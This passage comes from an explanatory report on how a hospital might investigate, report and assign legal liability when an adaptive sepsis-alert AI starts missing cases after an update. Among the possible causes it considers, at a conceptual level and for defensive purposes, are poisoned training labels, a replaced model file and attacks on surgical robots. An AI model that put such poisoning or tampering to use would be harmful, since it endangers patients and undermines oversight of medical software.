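| Continued use | Patients keep the benefit of the correct alarms, and the errors continue | The same, and the attacker can make the errors worse | Short-lived evidence expires |

Rollback, the obvious choice when trouble starts with an update, would fix only some of the four possible causes of the June failure. It would undo the effect of the mislabelled or falsified records, at least until the next retraining, but do little about the changed laboratory code, which causes errors in both versions. If an intruder replaced the model file through a contractor's account, rollback would restore the alarms, but the intruder could still use the account to replace the file again.

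A successful rollback can also mislead investigators. The alarms would recover in three of the four cases, two of which are breaches. Staff who see the recovery may decide the update was simply bad and close the case.

Disconnecting the software can do more harm than the original error. In the invented example of 1,000 patients with sepsis, the May version raised the alarm for 800 and the June version for 700, and the 100 lost alarms led to 12 deaths. If the other alarms prevent deaths at the same rate, switching the software off with nothing in its place would lead to 96 more deaths than the May version (800 × 0.12), eight times the 12 extra deaths from leaving the June version running.

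This calculation assumes that the June version gets no worse, but an intruder could make it worse. The harm an intruder could do through a sepsis alert is limited. Suppressing every alarm would be somewhat worse than switching the software off, because staff would think it was still working. An intruder who controlled an insulin pump, however, could give a fatal overdose. Whether to disconnect a device therefore depends at least as much on the worst harm it could do as on how likely a breach is. A hospital might reasonably keep a suspect sepsis alert running with extra checks, but immediately replace a suspect pump with injections.

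A hospital can isolate software partially. If the sepsis software needs only the hospital's own laboratory and ward systems, staff can close its outside connections and leave the internal ones open. That keeps out a remote intruder with little harm to patients, although it won't stop an insider or somebody who has already got into the hospital's network.

A manual procedure makes all of these choices easier. For sepsis, nurses could score every patient's temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure every four hours. At two minutes per check, a hospital with 300 patients would need 60 hours of nursing time a day, which it could probably manage for a few days but not for months. The hospital should test the procedure before an emergency. Nurses should take the measurements themselves, because if they copy numbers from a compromised monitor, they will repeat its errors.

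Several steps make sense whether the cause is a fault or a breach:

1. Copy the suspect model, its settings, the logs and recent patient data, starting with whatever will disappear soonest.
2. Start the manual procedure and re-examine current patients whom the software has rated as low risk.
3. Pause retraining and automatic updates, so that neither wrong labels nor an intruder's changes reach the next version.
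4. Change the system's passwords and close any remote connection it does not need.
5. Restore an earlier version only after checking that its file is the approved one and testing it on a fixed set of patients.

If a patient is in immediate danger, the second step can't wait for the first, but different people can usually do both at once. Pausing retraining is safe only alongside the manual procedure or a rollback, because on its own it keeps the bad version in use for longer.

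### Saving evidence before the repair

Copying has to come before repair because the repair can destroy the evidence. An engineer who reinstalls the June model to see whether that helps will overwrite an intruder's file. Even if this fixes the alarms, it removes the best proof of what caused the problem.

In *Could a cyberattack cause a death?*, Robertson argues to police officers that failed investigations of this kind go wrong at the beginning. If somebody classifies the event as a routine malfunction or a natural death on the first day, nobody asks for the digital evidence, and then software patches, retention limits and ordinary troubleshooting overwrite it.

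Robertson recommends a "preservation trigger", a short list of conditions under which investigators immediately put a hold on digital evidence, even if they don't yet know whether there was a crime. The conditions include an unexpected death involving a networked device, several patients affected in the same unit within a short time, readings that do not match a patient's condition, and unexplained remote access or updates.

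The argument rests on scenarios from Robertson's thesis, not on a series of real deaths, so it cannot show how often early misclassification has hidden an attack. The mechanism is still plausible because it requires only a wrong first guess and a short retention period. The triggers would work less well for the sepsis software than for a patient monitor. A 70-year-old's death from sepsis may not seem unexpected, and a cluster of patients missed by the software becomes visible only when somebody counts them. Loose sensors would also set off the trigger for mismatched readings. This is tolerable if a hold means copying files, but not if it means taking the monitor away from the patient.

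The way makers manage risk also makes early misclassification more likely. Pohjosaho, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety*, point out that ISO 14971, the main safety standard for medical devices, implicitly assumes that nobody causes a hazard on purpose. Separate teams often handle safety and security, each with its own risk register and review schedule. A safety team that looks for design errors and failed parts may close a case without consulting the security team.

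Their remedy is to keep the two methods separate but link every security risk that could endanger a patient to the safety file. For each linked risk, the maker multiplies two ratings. The first, how easily someone could exploit the weakness, stands in for the probability of a dangerous situation. The second, whether staff would notice in time, stands in for the probability that harm follows. This brings the risk to the safety team's attention, which is the main purpose. But the ratings only rank weaknesses, so their product is not a probability, and an investigator can't use it to estimate how likely it is that a breach caused a particular death.

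European law restricts what a maker may do to the evidence. Under Article 89 of the Medical Device Regulation, a maker must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the device in a way that might affect later evaluation of the cause. The AI Act has a similar rule, which Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, highlights in its summary of the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents. Neither rule should stop a hospital from protecting patients. A hospital and maker can satisfy both rules by copying the system, then informing the authority, and only then making repairs.

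### Six reporting deadlines

Six sets of rules may require a report, four in the EU and two in the United States. The EU rules include NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in essential sectors such as health care, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data. The US rules include HIPAA, which protects health information.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline | Does it matter whether the cause was hostile? |
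|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | The maker | Awareness of a serious incident that the device may have caused | 2 days for a serious public health threat, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, 15 otherwise | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider, usually the maker | Awareness of a serious incident. For medical devices, only infringements of fundamental rights count | 2 days if widespread, 15 otherwise | No |
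| NIS2, Article 23 | The hospital or another covered organisation | Awareness of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that | The early warning asks about it |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Whoever controls the data, usually the hospital | Awareness of a personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | No |
| FDA device reporting, 21 CFR Part 803 | The maker and the hospital | Awareness that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Makers also report some malfunctions | Maker: 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed. Hospital: 10 working days | No |
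| HIPAA breach notification | The hospital or another covered organisation | Discovery that somebody acquired, accessed, used or disclosed unsecured health information without permission | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days for patients | Sometimes |

None of these rules lets an organisation wait until it knows the cause. Suppose the hospital discovers the replaced model file at 9 a.m. on a Monday and links it to a death. In the EU, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the NIS2 notification and the GDPR notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the hospital tells the maker on Monday, the maker has until Thursday of the following week to report the death. By then, the investigators may only just have finished copying the logs.

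Of the six, only NIS2 expressly requires organisations to address malice in their reports. Where applicable, the early warning must indicate whether the organisation suspects that unlawful or malicious acts caused the incident, though after 24 hours it may well not know. The final report, a month later, must give the threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident, so the organisation does not have to be certain even then. If the incident is still going on, the organisation submits a progress report instead.

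A fault can also trigger most of these reporting deadlines. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data and services, so an accident that corrupts data can count if the consequences are serious enough. A "personal data breach" under the GDPR includes accidental loss and alteration. Under HIPAA, intent can matter indirectly. A clerk who makes an honest mistake in a record she is allowed to edit has probably not caused a reportable breach, but an employee who opens the same record to falsify it has arguably used it without permission.

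The reports also go to different authorities, following the divide Jung and Son describe between injuries and security weaknesses. The device regulator may hear only about the death, and the cybersecurity authority only about the strange login. In 2022, Biasin and colleagues asked how the device rules would fit together with NIS2, which was then still a proposal. Until regulators link the two kinds of report, a hospital can help by mentioning each report in the other.

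The European deadlines may change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission has proposed amending both the GDPR and NIS2, but the proposals were still under negotiation this summer.

All six rules are mainly about informing authorities. The GDPR and HIPAA can also require notices to the people affected, but those notices concern their data. A hospital could comply with all six rules and never tell the woman's family that the software may have missed her sepsis. Any duty to tell them has to come from national health law or professional ethics. The hospital also has a practical reason to tell the family early, because they can then ask for the logs before they expire. It can say, without choosing an explanation, that no alarm sounded, that the software had changed two weeks earlier, and that the cause is still under investigation.

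### When the AI Act reaches medical devices

The AI Act will add little to the reporting of injuries from medical devices. In the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), a "serious incident" includes death, serious harm to health, and the infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights. *Serious incident reporting*, a commercial guide from Standard Intelligence, explains that indirect harm counts, as when a doctor acts on a wrong analysis. But for medical devices, Taylor Wessing notes, the Act requires reports only of fundamental-rights infringements, so the sepsis death falls under the device rules. If the software missed sepsis mainly in patients of one ethnic group, the maker might have to report under both laws, whether the cause was biased data or a deliberate attack.

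*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's other main duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028, the same date as the logging duty.

The start date for Article 73 is less clear. The Omnibus does not list it among the postponed provisions, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rule that classifies medical devices as high-risk. Makers of medical devices therefore probably have no duties under Article 73 until August 2028.

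Devices already on the market by then will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption fits locked models better than adaptive ones. An adaptive system retrained monthly would lose the exemption within weeks if every retraining counted as a significant change, but if none counted, it could end up behaving very differently without ever coming under the Act. The Omnibus does not specify which changes are significant. Systems intended for use by public authorities, a category that may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

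Even the 2028 date may matter less than it seems, because the Omnibus lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. According to Taylor Wessing, the device law reform the Commission proposed in December 2025 would go further and make the device rules the primary framework.

### The EU's new product liability rules

In a product liability claim, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates these rules for software. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

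An adaptive system may come under the new rules after its first sale. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its aims, an AI system counts as newly made available at the moment continuous learning substantially modifies it (Council of the EU, 2024). The rules might therefore cover a system that was sold in 2025 and substantially modified by its own learning in 2027. Courts will have to decide whether they do, and which retrainings are substantial.

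A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The recitals add that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A maker can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety.

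The maker's control includes changes that it authorises or consents to. If the sepsis software is sold with a retraining function, the maker will probably remain liable for what a hospital's retraining produces. But if a hospital substantially modifies the software without the maker's consent and puts it into service, the law may treat the hospital as a manufacturer.

Courts must also consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, and a weakness that an attacker could exploit can itself be a defect. The maker's liability to the patient is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. A patient may receive less compensation if her negligent failure to install an update contributed to her injury.

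The next table applies these rules to the four possible causes of the June failure, assuming the maker first sold the software in 2027 and allowed the hospital to retrain it.

| Cause | How the family could argue that the software was defective | What the maker might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Changed laboratory code | It filled in a normal value without warning anyone | The laboratory gave no notice of the change |
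| Batch mislabelled by a clerk | It learned from 140 wrong labels without a check | The hospital supplied bad data |
| Records falsified by an employee | It learned from 140 wrong labels without a check | The employee knew how to get past any reasonable check |
| Replaced model file | It ran a file that nobody had approved | No reasonable protection would have stopped this attacker |

In all four cases, including those of the clerk and the employee, the family can argue that the software should have withstood what happened, so the family may not have to prove who caused the failure or why. But a product does not have to withstand everything, so a court might find no defect if the software had every protection people could expect and an exceptionally skilled attacker still got in. The family would then have no product liability claim against the maker.

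The maker can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A new kind of backdoor might fit this defence better than a mislabelled batch. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not the maker's own knowledge. Member states may exclude the defence for some products.

### Proof when the cause stays unknown

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to get evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, and it can protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

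These rules leave two gaps. They apply only once a lawsuit has begun, so they wouldn't by themselves have helped someone like Erin Ralph, who sought evidence about the TruDi surgical system before deciding whether to sue. They also don't harmonise disclosure by third parties, so if the family sues the maker but the hospital holds the logs, access will depend on national law.

The court presumes a defect in two other situations. One is an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, though a missed alarm rarely qualifies. The other is a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, which the recitals say includes a product lacking legally required means of logging. A maker that leaves out a required log may therefore find it harder both to investigate the harm and to defend itself.

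The presumption most relevant to an unexplained failure applies when, even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, the causal link or both, especially because of technical complexity. The court must then presume whichever of these is too difficult to prove, if the claimant shows that it is *likely*. The recitals name machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The defendant may rebut this presumption, like the others.

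A sepsis alert is also covered by a provision on products meant to prevent damage, for which a recital gives smoke alarms as an example. If such a product fails to do its job, courts must take that failure into account. However, a better later version does not on its own make the earlier one defective, so the family can't win just by showing that the August version would have raised the alarm.

Proving that the defect caused a particular death may still be the hardest part. Suppose 36 of the 100 patients who lost their alarm in the June update died. The update caused 12 of these deaths, and the other 24 patients would have died even with an alarm. For each of the 36 families, the chance that the missed alarm caused their relative's death is then one in three.

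The directive's effect on these families is uncertain. If the June version was defective, the court presumes causation when the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect". A death from untreated sepsis after a missed alarm seems to qualify. But the maker could respond that two thirds of these patients would have died anyway. If courts accept such statistics as a rebuttal, all 36 families could lose, including the 12 whose relatives the update killed; otherwise, all 36 could win. The directive also doesn't specify whether a one-in-three chance is enough to make something "likely".

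The time limit partly allows for slow investigations. A claimant has three years to bring a claim from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The three years do not begin while nobody could reasonably have known that the software was defective. The final limit is generally ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, which could matter for an adaptive system.

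### Product liability and negligence in the United States

American law has no equivalent set of presumptions for complex products. A claimant usually has to show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. With a probability of one in three, none of the 36 families would meet that standard. Some states, however, allow partial compensation for a lost chance of survival in malpractice cases.

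The claimant can argue that the product was defective, that somebody was negligent, or both. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues explain that a defect claim concerns the safety of the product, while a negligence claim concerns the conduct of the people behind it. They note that American courts often look for a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the harm, and that a victim may find it impossible to prove one for a complex AI system. Their three case studies cover cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots, so the paper offers no direct evidence about medicine. But even when they assume a cooperative defendant who hands over documents, training data and logs, they find that an expert would struggle to prove the cause.

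Earlier versions of an adaptive system may help claimants. If the May version would have caught the patient and the hospital kept a copy, that version could serve as the alternative design. The claimant would still have to show that it was better overall, since a retrained model can miss some patients the earlier version would have caught but catch more of the others.

Some American courts also accept circumstantial evidence of a defect under the malfunction doctrine. A jury may infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that usually results from one and the claimant has ruled out other causes well enough. This helps a claimant who doesn't know exactly what went wrong, but it helps less when a breach is a serious possibility, because she may have to rule out an intruder too.

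Negligence depends more on the cause, because the claimant has to identify a precaution that a careful hospital or maker would have taken. Ending a former contractor's access guards against an intruder but not against a clerk's mistake. Other precautions guard against both. For example, if the hospital had compared a sample of the new labels with the original charts, it might have found the 140 errors whether they were accidental or deliberate. A claimant who can't establish the cause therefore has a stronger case if the missing precaution was one that guards against both.

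A criminal's act can also relieve a careless company of liability for an injury, but generally not if the act was foreseeable. The FDA has issued detailed guidance on cybersecurity, so a maker would find it hard to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. For the highest-risk devices, federal premarket approval has barred many claims under state law since *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008. Most AI devices reach the market by other routes, so this affects relatively few of them.

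### Attacked surgical robots

In *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures*, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022) consider a case in which an attack on a surgical robot injures a patient and investigators cannot clearly identify the attacker. An attacker might alter the surgeon's commands, take over the robot's controls or reprogram it. They cite experiments in which researchers delayed or changed the messages between surgeon and robot and hijacked the robot. An injury from such an attack could look like one from an ordinary malfunction.

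They conclude that Danish law can deal with such a case adequately, largely because it focuses on the harmful effects and depends little on whether the failure was one of safety or security. This benefits the patient. She can sue or seek money through a separate public compensation scheme, in which case the maker is no longer a party.

Their case is easier than the sepsis one in one respect, because they assume an attack took place and only the attacker is unknown. But if compensation depends on the injury and not on the type of failure, the same approach should work when nobody knows whether there was an attack. The analysis predates the new directive and covers one country, so it does not show that patients elsewhere in the EU would do as well. The directive lets member states use compensation schemes when nobody can be held liable, but does not require them to create any.

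The distinction between a breach and a fault matters more once the patient has been paid. A company that has compensated her can try to recover the money from others who are liable, and the hospital and maker may have a contract that divides responsibility for security and for data. Prosecutors, unlike the family, would have to prove that the employee falsified the records on purpose. If they can't, the hospital may have to decide whether to let the employee keep editing the records its software learns from.
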